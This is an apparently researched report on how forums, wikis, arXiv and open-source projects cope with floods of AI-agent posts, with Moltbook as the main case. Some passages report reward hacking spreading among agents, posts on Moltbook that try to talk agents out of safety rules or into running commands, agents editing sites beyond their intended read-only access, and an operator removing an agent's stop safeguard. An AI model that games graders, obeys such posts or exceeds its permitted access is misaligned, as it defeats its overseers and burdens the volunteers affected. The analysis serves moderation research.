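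Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts in two months, a heavy load for a new site. Even 20,000 bans would be more than 300 a day. One person could issue a day's bans in about 20 minutes at four seconds each, but checking each account for three minutes would take over 16 hours. Digg probably banned many of the accounts in groups. The total leaves out the accounts Digg missed, which matter more for judging whether its moderation failed.

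Votes are particularly hard to moderate because they contain no text. A moderator can recognise an irrelevant wiki page at a glance, but a fake vote looks like a real one. The only evidence is in the account's history and connections, and on a two-month-old site real users have almost no history either. An established forum can give more weight to votes from members who joined years ago.

The second reason could explain the closure even if there had been no bots. People use a site like Digg largely because others post and comment there, so a new site has to persuade many people to move at about the same time, and new social sites often fail to do this. A company might also prefer to blame bots, which threaten every platform, rather than admit that too few people wanted its product.

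The two problems probably made each other worse. Each fake account has more influence when fewer real users vote, and rankings full of spam give real users a reason to leave. If 1,000 fake accounts vote as often as everyone else, they cast about 1% of the votes on a site with 100,000 real voters, but 17% on a site with 5,000. To separate the causes, Digg would need to show how many people joined, how many returned after their first week, and whether those who saw more spam were more likely to leave. Without these figures, the closure is weak evidence that automated accounts alone can destroy a well-staffed site, and better evidence that a new site has little time to solve the problem.

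Digg has since returned as a news aggregator that selects stories itself, so it depends less on knowing whether each voter is a person.

### Load, reviewers and outcomes

Of these cases, only DseWiki has usable figures for both the load and the work moderators did. For most of the others, even the number of reviewers is missing, so nobody can calculate how far the load exceeded their capacity.

| Case | Load | Reviewers | Time to discovery | Outcome |
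|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki, May–July 2026 | About 13,000 edits in the peak week; about 400 new pages a day at one point | One moderator, deleting about 100 pages a day | Nine days to notice spam; about three months for outsiders to identify AI agents | Main flood stopped on 22 June; clean-up took five more weeks; open editing ended on 4 September |
| Wikimedia projects, 2026 | Millions of requests; some unapproved edits | Volunteer editors and security staff; number unknown | Months after the May outage | Edits not published; possible contribution to the outage |
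| Kingsbury's Mastodon server, 2025 | Regular applications; number unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Kingsbury doubted that screening could continue |
| datasci.social, August 2026 | Attempted sign-ups up by more than 1,000%; starting level unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| toot.wales | One agent's appeal | Unknown | Unknown | Agent suspended; result of appeal unknown |
| "Boom Protocol" registrations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
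| iLands, September 2026 | Many agents, each sending a little email; total unknown | The recipients themselves | Unknown | Founder found no central instruction |
| Digg, January–March 2026 | Tens of thousands of banned accounts; number missed unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Closed after two months; later returned as a news aggregator |

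## What happens on a network where nearly every account is an agent?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has topic communities, called "submolts", where members post, comment and vote. Most sites try to keep bots out, but Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, wanted a network that only agents could post to directly, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. People could read the posts, and the site's slogan was "Humans welcome to observe". Moltbook provides the largest public record of how much agents post when a site invites them and which measures change their behavior.

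### Joining, posting and moderating

Agents use Moltbook through its programming interface (API), which lets software read and write posts without opening a web page. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joined. Its owner installed a file of instructions called skill.md, the agent registered with a single request, and the owner then confirmed the account by email and with a post on X.

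The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works through a list of recurring tasks on a timer called a heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions added a task to this list: download and follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. The checklist covered reading the feed, commenting and posting. Owners could also write their agent's personality and tell it what to post.

There is little reliable information about who moderated the site. SecureMolt's *Moltbook*, an online guide and a weak source, reports that Schlicht left the job largely to an AI assistant called Clawd Clawderberg, which deleted spam and enforced basic standards without explicit guidance. A great deal of spam still stayed up long enough for researchers to collect it.

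### Growth and decline

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 149 agents on 30 January and over 27,000 by 5 February. By then the agents had made 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Checking them all at ten seconds each would have taken about 19 people working eight hours a day for the nine days the data cover.

The real load was much heavier, because Zhang and colleagues used an archive that missed most comments. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes the collection, reports that it holds at least one comment for only 23.8% of the posts that received any. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day in early February. Checking that day's comments at the same pace would have taken more than 760 people.

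De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that the number of agents active on Moltbook each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than nine-tenths. The site went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February after a security breach. Meta agreed to buy it in March and said existing customers could keep using it temporarily, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. By October the site was still running and received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

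Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within five days of Schlicht starting work on it. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of the claimed total, posted or commented in the first eight months. Registering took one request, so a simple script could create accounts in a loop, and many accounts never did anything. The security company Wiz, which had found Moltbook's database open to anyone, traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

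Zerhoudi and colleagues instead concluded that there were no bot farms, after finding 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all to exactly one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names. A moderator who blocked those accounts one by one would have to make 136 decisions to stop what was probably one operator.

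### How much of the content was harmful

Three studies sorted Moltbook content into similar categories. "Toxic" covers insults and harassment, "manipulative" covers pressure such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience, and "malicious" covers acts such as scams and password theft.

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study and covered posts from before 1 February. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 381 posts, and a language model, GPT-5.2, then labelled the rest. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) also used a language model to label posts, on a sample five times as large. Staff at 10a Labs checked about 400 labels by hand, and a security expert reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched each item to the most similar group of posts in an already labelled set, apparently the one from Jiang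 and colleagues, and gave it that group's label.

| Study | Sample | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, 27–31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3%, including 0.2% with no type |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, 27 January–9 March | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

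The totals from Jiang and colleagues and 10a Labs nearly match, but this is partly luck, since Jiang and colleagues found mostly toxic posts and 10a Labs found mostly manipulative ones. 10a Labs warns that its "manipulative" label may be too broad. People also found toxicity hard to judge. When Jiang and colleagues' two annotators first labelled 100 posts, their agreement on toxicity (kappa) was 0.44, and it rose to 0.75 after they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the guidelines. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels 91.86% of the time, but agreement was easier to reach because about 73% of posts were safe.

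The figure from Zerhoudi and colleagues deserves the least weight. Their method classed 48% of items about economics as malicious, compared with 6% in the first study. Cryptocurrency spam grew in February, which could explain part of the gap, but the method copies labels from similar posts, so it could also have spread one mistake across thousands of near-identical items.

Averages also don't show the hours that matter most to a moderator. Jiang and colleagues found that 66.71% of posts were harmful in one busy hour on 31 January. One agent made 4,535 nearly identical posts less than ten seconds apart. 10a Labs documented two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A moderator who spent four seconds on each post would need about five and a half hours to review that minute's posts.

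Most of this flood would have been easy to remove in bulk. De Marzo and colleagues identified flooded threads by checking whether fewer than half of the comments had unique text and whether few accounts had written them. These threads made up 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, half of all those stored. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, ten accounts wrote a fifth of the harmful items. On Moltbook, blocking a few accounts early would have removed much of the load, unlike in the Twitch raids, where many accounts each sent one message.

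### Votes as a warning signal

Reddit's moderators get some help from members who vote bad posts down, but Moltbook's agents almost never downvoted. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

A moderator could not have used upvotes to find harmful posts on the site, whether the votes were real or faked. Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching to find attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules. These posts scored six times as high as others, and the researchers concluded that the site rewarded attacks. The scores are doubtful, however, because the top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the dataset. Accounts that never posted may have voted, but another post published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system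 by sending 50 votes at once.

### Moderating by changing the instructions

Moltbook could try to change agents' behaviour by editing the checklist they kept downloading, without reviewing any posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes across 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after each one, usually for seven days on either side.

| Date | Change | Measured effect |
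|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
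| 25 February | New posts stay pending until the agent solves a maths puzzle; looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints worked immediately, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became a step in the checklist. For example, skill.md had long recommended upvoting good content, but 97.3% of comments had no upvotes.

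The evidence for a sharp line between advice and explicit steps is weaker than this suggests. The instruction not to post out of habit reads as advice, yet the researchers credit it with halving the number of posts. Explicit steps also did not always work. After the March checklist made it agents' top priority to reply to comments on their own posts, the share of threads where authors took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, and the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The data end a few days after this change, so a slower effect could have followed.

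The study had no comparison group, and other things were also changing on a site this new. In the main community, cryptocurrency posts fell by 83% after the February ban, but the published shares imply that all other posts there fell by about 79%, so most of the drop came from a general decline in posting. The cryptocurrency share fell to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, so the ban may have worked with a delay, but the share then jumped to 53.1%.

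The cap on new agents' comments has a similar problem. First-day comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the permitted 20. The cap could have caused this if a few new agents had written most of the comments. But the cap applied only to new agents, and comments collapsed across the whole site that week, to under 10,000 a day.

The maths puzzle may have worked better than the researchers thought. They call it a failure because the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled. But the share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so although total posts rose by 160%, verified posts rose by only about 19%. If pending posts stayed hidden, the puzzle held back most of the surge. Knowing how much of the spam was in those hidden posts would settle whether it worked.

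Even so, Moltbook's instruction files probably influenced how much its agents posted somewhat, and such files are about the easiest way for a site to reduce how fast posts arrive. They work only on agents that fetch and follow them. The agents that reached DseWiki had come to solve their own tasks, and a spammer's script can skip the file.

### Written limits and enforced limits

Sources disagree about whether Moltbook had any rate limits. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, states that the platform had no rate limits to stop one operator from posting thousands of times a minute. But the archived instruction files contain a comment limit from 31 January and limits for new agents from 8 February. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) also reports that the API accepted only about 100 requests a minute.

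Moltbook had written limits but did not enforce them consistently. After the site introduced a limit of three posts, new agents still averaged 3.57 on their first day, so some must have exceeded it. Among the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March, a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than one second. The busiest of them took 58,995 actions in at most 40 days, or nearly 1,500 a day, so it must have broken the limit of 100 comments a day unless nearly all of its actions were posts. If the site had held every account to one post every 30 minutes, the 4,535 posts that Jiang and colleagues traced to one agent would have taken 94 days.

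De Marzo and colleagues noticed that flooded threads often stopped at suspiciously round totals, such as 505 or 1,005 comments, which they attribute to limits enforced by the API.

Li's statement is too broad for the whole site, but it fits the way operators used the site. A limit on each account does little when one person can register any number of accounts. If the API allowed each account 100 requests a minute, an operator with 50 accounts could make 5,000 posts a minute, and the average operator had more than 50. Li was also describing the system that the security breach exposed, before Moltbook introduced its limits for new agents.

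### Agents or people?

These studies cannot show what agents do on their own, because people could post through agents' accounts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), noted that some people appeared to be posing as AI. The exposed database let outsiders post as any agent. Moltbook also made agents pass a test before posting, but 10a Labs notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through the API. Several of the most widely shared screenshots of Moltbook posts were fake, according to Platformer.

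Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents acting autonomously from those prompted by people. An agent on a heartbeat, a scheduled trigger, should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as leaning autonomous, and 36.8% scored above 1, which Li reads as leaning human. The remaining 36.7% were unclear.

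Li used the February shutdown as a second test. Owners had to reconnect every agent afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's reading, since owners who prompted their agents by hand would have noticed the shutdown first.

But irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved. Of the 100 very active agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing because they acted in rapid bursts with long pauses. The typical gap between comments from the busiest of them was 0.012 seconds, too short for a person to type one. Regular timing is ambiguous too, because a simple bot with fixed rules can also run on a timer.

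Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours and inferred that people were running most agents interactively. The pattern could also have arisen because some owners switched their computers off at night.

A burst of 5,000 posts in a minute is just as hard for moderators to check if a person started the script, but who is behind the posts matters a great deal for predicting how agents will behave. A forum cannot use the share of harmful posts on Moltbook to estimate how often an agent will turn abusive without being told to. Li found that none of six widely reported phenomena, including an invented religion and hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

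### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls every account. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) presents evidence that reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating, can spread through groups of AI agents.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure.

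If agents on a shared site behave the same way, removing a bad example will not undo its effect on agents that have already read it, and they may pass it on in messages the moderator does not see. The moderator would have to remove it before other agents read it, which may leave very little time. On the forum with one moderator on duty, the average check on a busy day finishes 24 minutes after an item arrives, nearly as long as the trick took to spread.

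On Moltbook, half of the posts that drew any comments got the first one within 55 seconds, so removal might have to be even faster there. But these quick replies are weak evidence that agents were reading the posts, because each reply shared only about 3% of its vocabulary with the post it answered.

The agents in the DeepMind simulation worked as a team on set tasks and could see that a shortcut earned credit, whereas agents on Moltbook, a social site, had no score to gain from copying a scam. The nearest equivalent on Moltbook is a post that urges agents to install untrusted software or run a command, and 10a Labs found many of these. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, but an agent that agreed in a comment may not have carried out the instructions.

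DseWiki resembles the simulation more closely than Moltbook does, because DseWiki's agents also shared answers to set tasks. The moderator deleted pages in the evenings, and hundreds of agents could have read them by then.

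## Do rate limits and entry rules keep the flow within capacity?

Deleting a post does little good once other agents have read it, so many sites also try to limit how many posts arrive. A rate limit caps how many actions an account or address can take in a given period, and an entry rule determines who can have an account. Rate limits depend heavily on entry rules, because an operator who can open accounts freely can get around almost any per-account limit.

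### The token bucket

Many sites enforce rate limits with a method called a token bucket:

1. The site gives each account a counter (the bucket), which holds permissions to post (tokens).
2. It adds tokens at a fixed rate, r, until the bucket reaches its maximum, b.
3. Each post uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the site refuses further posts until the next token arrives.

Suppose a forum gives each member 50 tokens a day at even intervals, lets them save up to five, and charges one token per post. A member with five saved can make five posts in a row and then one about every 29 minutes, for a maximum of 55 in a day. In general, an account can make at most b + r × t posts in t days, where b is the most tokens it can save and r is the number it receives each day.

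Saved tokens suit people, who often post several times in one visit and then leave. They would also let an attacker with 200 full buckets make 1,000 posts at once. The forum could start new accounts with an empty bucket, which would delay their first post by 29 minutes. But even a strict limit on each account would have done little against the Twitch raids, because about four in five bots sent only one message.

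### Why many accounts defeat a limit

If each account can make r posts a day, K accounts can make K × r. Suppose a forum limits each account to 50 posts a day, 5% of posts need review, and the moderators can review 500 posts a day. An account posting at the limit creates an average of 2.5 reviews a day, so the moderators can keep up with 200 such accounts. An operator with 1,000 accounts could make 50,000 posts a day without any account exceeding the limit, and 2,500 of those posts would need review, five times what the moderators can handle.

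Ordinary members leave most of their allowance unused. A thousand people who each post twice a day need 100 reviews a day, which leaves room for 160 accounts posting at the full limit. If agents' posts were so plausible that moderators had to check every one, there would be room for only eight of those accounts.

The forum could lower the limit, but to stay within capacity it would have to restrict 1,000 accounts to ten posts a day each, or 10,000 accounts to one post a day each. A limit that low would restrict active members, while the operator would only need a script to register more accounts.

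A site can also apply its limit to something other than an account.

| Limit on | How an operator can get round it | Who else it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | Open more accounts | Very active members |
| Each network address | Spread the accounts over many addresses | People who share an address, such as pupils at one school |
| Each operator | Hide that the accounts belong together | Few people, if the site can identify operators |
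| The whole site | No way round, but a flood can use up the allowance | Everyone |

Limits on IP addresses work best against careless operators, whose agents may nearly all connect through one cloud provider, as they did on DseWiki. An operator who wants to hide can use residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home connections.

Only a site-wide limit guarantees a maximum load. With 500 reviews available, the forum could accept 10,000 posts a day. The moderators would keep up, but if agents tried to make 90,000 posts and people 2,000, and the forum accepted posts at random, only about 220 of the people's posts would get through.

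### Making accounts scarce

Bans achieve little when accounts are free. The Linux news site LWN describes how the curl project, which develops an open-source data transfer program, tried banning people who used AI to write security reports. Anyone it banned could open a new account the next day.

Charging for accounts makes it more expensive to flood the forum. At $5 an account, the 200 accounts that would fill the forum's review capacity cost $1,000. If moderators ban each one after two days on average, replacing them costs the operator $500 a day. At one cent an account, replacing them costs $1 a day.

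Manual approval lets an administrator check one application instead of up to 50 posts a day. But AI-written applications have weakened this check, as Kyle Kingsbury found on Mastodon. Rejecting doubtful applications also shuts out real people who write briefly or in a second language.

Invitations make existing members responsible for newcomers, but if every account gets two invitations a month, one dishonest account can grow to more than 500,000 in a year. The site can slow this by reserving invitations for established members, and it can remove everyone a bad account invited. There is little direct evidence on how well invitations work against agents. Requiring them also excludes people who know nobody on the site, whom a volunteer project may most want to recruit.

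Identity checks hinder mass sign-ups more than email checks do, because phone numbers and documents are harder to get in bulk. Twitch introduced phone verification alongside other defences, so its separate effect is unknown. Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or need to stay anonymous. Moltbook asked for a link to another social media account, which is a weaker check.

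Administrators can charge a fee for each account or submission. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has so far rejected the idea. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) gives three reasons: international payments are complicated, refunds and complaints would create more work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real problems. A five-dollar fee means little to a company but could stop a student in a poor country. Japan's patent office charges for applications and still had a surge, so a modest fee may not deter people who expect a valuable return.

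Refundable deposits would cost honest contributors less. But someone has to decide when to keep the money, and people who lose a deposit have a strong reason to appeal.

Waiting periods are the weakest barrier against a patient operator. If new accounts must wait a week, the operator can register 200 today, start posting next week, and keep spare accounts ready to replace any that moderators ban. The rule delays the first wave of posts by a week and then has little effect. It mostly burdens honest newcomers, because they usually arrive with something to say that day.

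### arXiv's cap on papers

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers publish papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

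The rise does not show that the cap failed, because the published totals can't be used to tell how many papers it kept out. If it kept out 1,000 in October, the total would otherwise have been 43,152. A doubling in two years is growth of about 3% a month, so another record was likely anyway. October also has an extra day, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. This is weak evidence that the cap worked, since conference deadlines alone could shift a month's total by that much.

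The cap also affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers a month. If most submitters send one, even a fully effective cap would barely change the total. Some of those people may have saved a third paper for November or asked a co-author to submit it, since five co-authors can submit ten papers a month. Judging the cap would require arXiv to publish the number of papers per submitter before and after October, how many papers moderators examined closely, and how long this took.

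These submitters are people who use AI and put their own names on their papers. Few would risk their reputations and careers by opening 50 fake accounts, so a cap that works on arXiv could still fail against agents.

Limits on submissions per author can be unfair if they count every co-author of a paper. At a conference with such a rule, a student could lose their only paper because a prolific supervisor had reached the limit. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, 2025) proposes a different way to choose which papers to reject, and reports case studies in which it was fairer than the rules of CVPR 2025, a large computer vision conference. arXiv avoids this problem by counting a paper only against the person who submits it.

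Two earlier arXiv rules required more judgement. In October 2025, arXiv began requiring peer review before it would accept computer science reviews and position papers, according to The Decoder. This spared its volunteer moderators some work but passed the checking to reviewers at journals and conferences, who may be just as short of time. arXiv later announced a ban on authors who submit unchecked AI content. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv could enforce the ban at scale. A person usually has to establish that an author did not check a paper, which is harder to automate than counting a submitter's papers.

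### curl's security reports

curl tried several entry rules within a year, and Stenberg published figures on what followed each one. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a team of seven experienced maintainers, the people who look after the code. They received three or four security reports a week, and assessing one took from a few hours to several days.

From April 2019 curl paid people who found security flaws. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. But the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, as many people reported problems that AI had invented. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, according to LWN, and then people stopped admitting it. curl ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive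 to send invalid reports.

Money was probably not the whole explanation. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the programme, showed no meaningful rise in reports to comparable projects that also paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Stenberg could not explain why curl had attracted so many more.

curl returned to HackerOne in March, without payments. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that the invented problems had almost gone and that 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In the time that 100 reports took to arrive in 2025, fewer than five of them real, the team now received about 200, of which some 31 were real and 169 were not. Many of the 169 described ordinary bugs, but the team still had to assess each one.

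Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. People from 27 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying could hardly have improved reports to the Linux kernel. Accurate reports can also take longer to handle than junk. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that curl cannot ignore accurate reports because leaving real flaws unfixed would put its users at risk.

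The maintainers set the limit for the whole project to zero by closing the reporting form from 1 July to 3 August. Only about one person emailed a report anyway. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes relief within days and time to review contributions that had been waiting. No urgent vulnerability came up, though Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had found flaws that nobody reported. The pause probably postponed many reports instead of preventing them.

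By October curl was receiving about ten reports a day for several days running, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Even at two hours each, they would take 20 hours of work a day. From 26 October the project asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of recent reports had fallen below the "high" severity level. Publishing them gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before curl releases the fix.

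This change aims to raise capacity by having more people share the work, rather than to slow arrivals. Stenberg acknowledges that it does not reduce the work per report.

Reports fell to eight in the week to 21 November, none of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email. One quiet week is little evidence of a lasting drop, and his 5 December email again described quite a large number of reports, with 19 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. It also reported a record number of new contributors, many apparently helped by AI. The maintainers still approve every contribution by hand, so the extra help also takes some of their time.

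### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub, which hosts the code of curl and many other projects, introduced several controls during 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before adding it to the project.

On 13 February GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) suggests the collaborators-only setting for critical phases of development. This setting works like an invitation rule and turns away every first-time contributor. In June GitHub extended the same option to issues, the pages where people report bugs, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

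On 17 June GitHub introduced a milder control that lets projects cap how many pull requests an outside contributor has open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts do not count towards the cap. Since 6 August an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

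A token bucket grants new permissions at a fixed rate, however far behind the reviewers are. But under GitHub's cap, a contributor gets a permission back only when a pull request closes, so submissions slow down when reviews do. With a cap of two open pull requests, someone can submit about two changes a week if each review takes a week, and two a month if it takes a month.

The cap limits how many pull requests a contributor can have open at once, but not the total they submit, because they can close their own before anyone reviews them and open new ones. It also applies per user, so an operator with 50 accounts could have 100 pull requests open under a cap of two.

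Projects set very different limits on open pull requests per user. At GRASS, a mapping program, the limit is 20. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, chose that number to stop one person from flooding the project without bothering regular contributors. Nobody was exempt, so the cap would also restrict a trusted contributor's account if someone hijacked it.

By 24 October curl had lowered its cap to two for all contributors, whether or not they use AI. In January Stenberg had expected automatic tests to filter out bad pull requests before a person saw them. By October the number of AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and some contributors seemed not to understand their own changes. GitHub's announcements include no figures on whether the caps reduced maintainers' work. curl lowered its cap at about the same time as the change to public reports, so the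 effect of either one cannot be determined from later trends.

### Wikipedia's approval of bots

English Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in 2024, requires approval before a bot starts work. The operator must apply separately for each task, describing what the bot will do and at what rate. A volunteer panel, the Bot Approvals Group, typically allows a short trial, and the operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes. The group then approves or rejects the task.

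A bot needs its own account, normally with "Bot" at the end of its name, and its page must identify the operator's account. The operator must answer questions and repair any damage. Except for the most urgent tasks, bots must edit slowly enough for people to review their work when necessary, and by custom they make at most 20 edits a minute without special permission. The policy suggests, but does not require, a switch that lets other contributors stop the bot. Any administrator can block an unapproved bot at once.

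At twenty edits a minute, a bot can make 28,800 a day. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 1,440 hours, so the speed limit alone could not keep the work within capacity. The trial protects reviewers most. A bot with fixed rules treats similar pages alike, so reviewers can learn a lot about its next 50,000 edits from 50 trial edits, but much less about those of an AI agent that writes each edit from scratch. The policy already bars unsupervised bots from most changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, unless the operator can show that there will be no false positives or the community accepts the risk.

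On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia volunteers adopted a stricter rule on text from language models. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about such text. The earlier rule prohibited only using AI to write articles from scratch. The new one also prohibits using it to write or rewrite parts of articles, with two exceptions. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces these exceptions, which let editors use AI to translate articles from other languages and to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions.

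The ban can save time once someone recognises AI text, because editors no longer have to argue about whether the text is good enough, but it doesn't help them recognise it. In October, IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reported that some AI text was still getting through.

The agent TomWikiAssist tested the older bot policy just before this change. It began editing in the first week of March and wrote several articles about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles flagged the style on 6 March. The agent then replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, an editor blocked it for running bot scripts without approval, and the agent later conceded on its blog that it had not applied.

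TomWikiAssist edited about as fast as a person, so a limit of 20 edits a minute would not have affected it. Editors also tried to halt the agent with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude models stop responding. This worked the first time but failed about a week later. The Wikipedian reports evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent named a person as its operator, but editors could not be sure the name was correct.

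Editors caught this agent partly because it admitted what it was. According to ForkLog, the editor who blocked it thought the community was lucky, because other operators want their agents to stay hidden. Later that month, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which used residential proxies and ignored warnings. Nobody had applied for approval to run it, so editors recognised it from its edits and blocked it. The OpenAI agents that edited Wikimedia sites had not gone through the approval process either.

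Approval therefore binds only operators who declare themselves, and they are also the most likely to behave well without it. The 300 daily edits on the railway wiki could come from 15 undeclared accounts making 20 edits each. None would look unusually fast, and reviewers would have no approval requests to examine.

### Limits set by the operator

Operators know which agents are theirs, so they can avoid the many-accounts problem by giving all their agents one shared limit for each outside site. If a company allows its agents ten edits a day in total on any one wiki, that limit holds whether it runs 20 agents or 20,000. A shared limit for each recipient would also have caught the flood of email from iLands, where no single agent sent very much.

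The operator has to enforce the limit outside the agent. OpenAI intended its agents only to read the web, but they found sites where they could write. A written instruction to edit sparingly might also have failed, but software that blocked or counted every outgoing edit could have stopped the flood of edits on DseWiki early.

A cooperative operator can still create a lot of work. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which looks for security flaws in open-source projects, requires projects to sign up. curl did so in late October, and on 5 November it received one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Each report included a way to reproduce the problem, and many suggested a fix. At its autumn 2025 rate, curl would have received that many reports in about three months.

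In his weekly email of 14 November, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers considered five of the 45 findings real vulnerabilities and almost all the others ordinary bugs. That is 11%, a little below the share among all reports in spring. When another 25 findings arrived in early December, curl postponed them until after its next release.

An operator could send a few findings a week, starting with the most serious. This would suit the maintainers, but the flaws would stay unfixed for longer, and Stenberg expects that someone else would have found and reported them anyway. It might be better to send serious findings immediately and let the project choose the pace for the rest. Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so most could have waited.

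The edits that each operator allows also add up. If 200 companies each allowed ten edits a day, a wiki could receive 2,000 a day. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that the available controls on agents on the open internet increasingly depend on shared rules and infrastructure that no single organisation runs. Companies are easier to count than accounts, but anyone can run an agent with open-source software. The person behind TomWikiAssist did so and apparently removed a safeguard that got in the way.

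### Who should bear the cost of review

Reviewers now bear most of the cost of checking edits, although operators decide how many to send. At $20 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1. An operator who had to pay that dollar would stop sending edits worth less than $1 to them, even without a rate limit.

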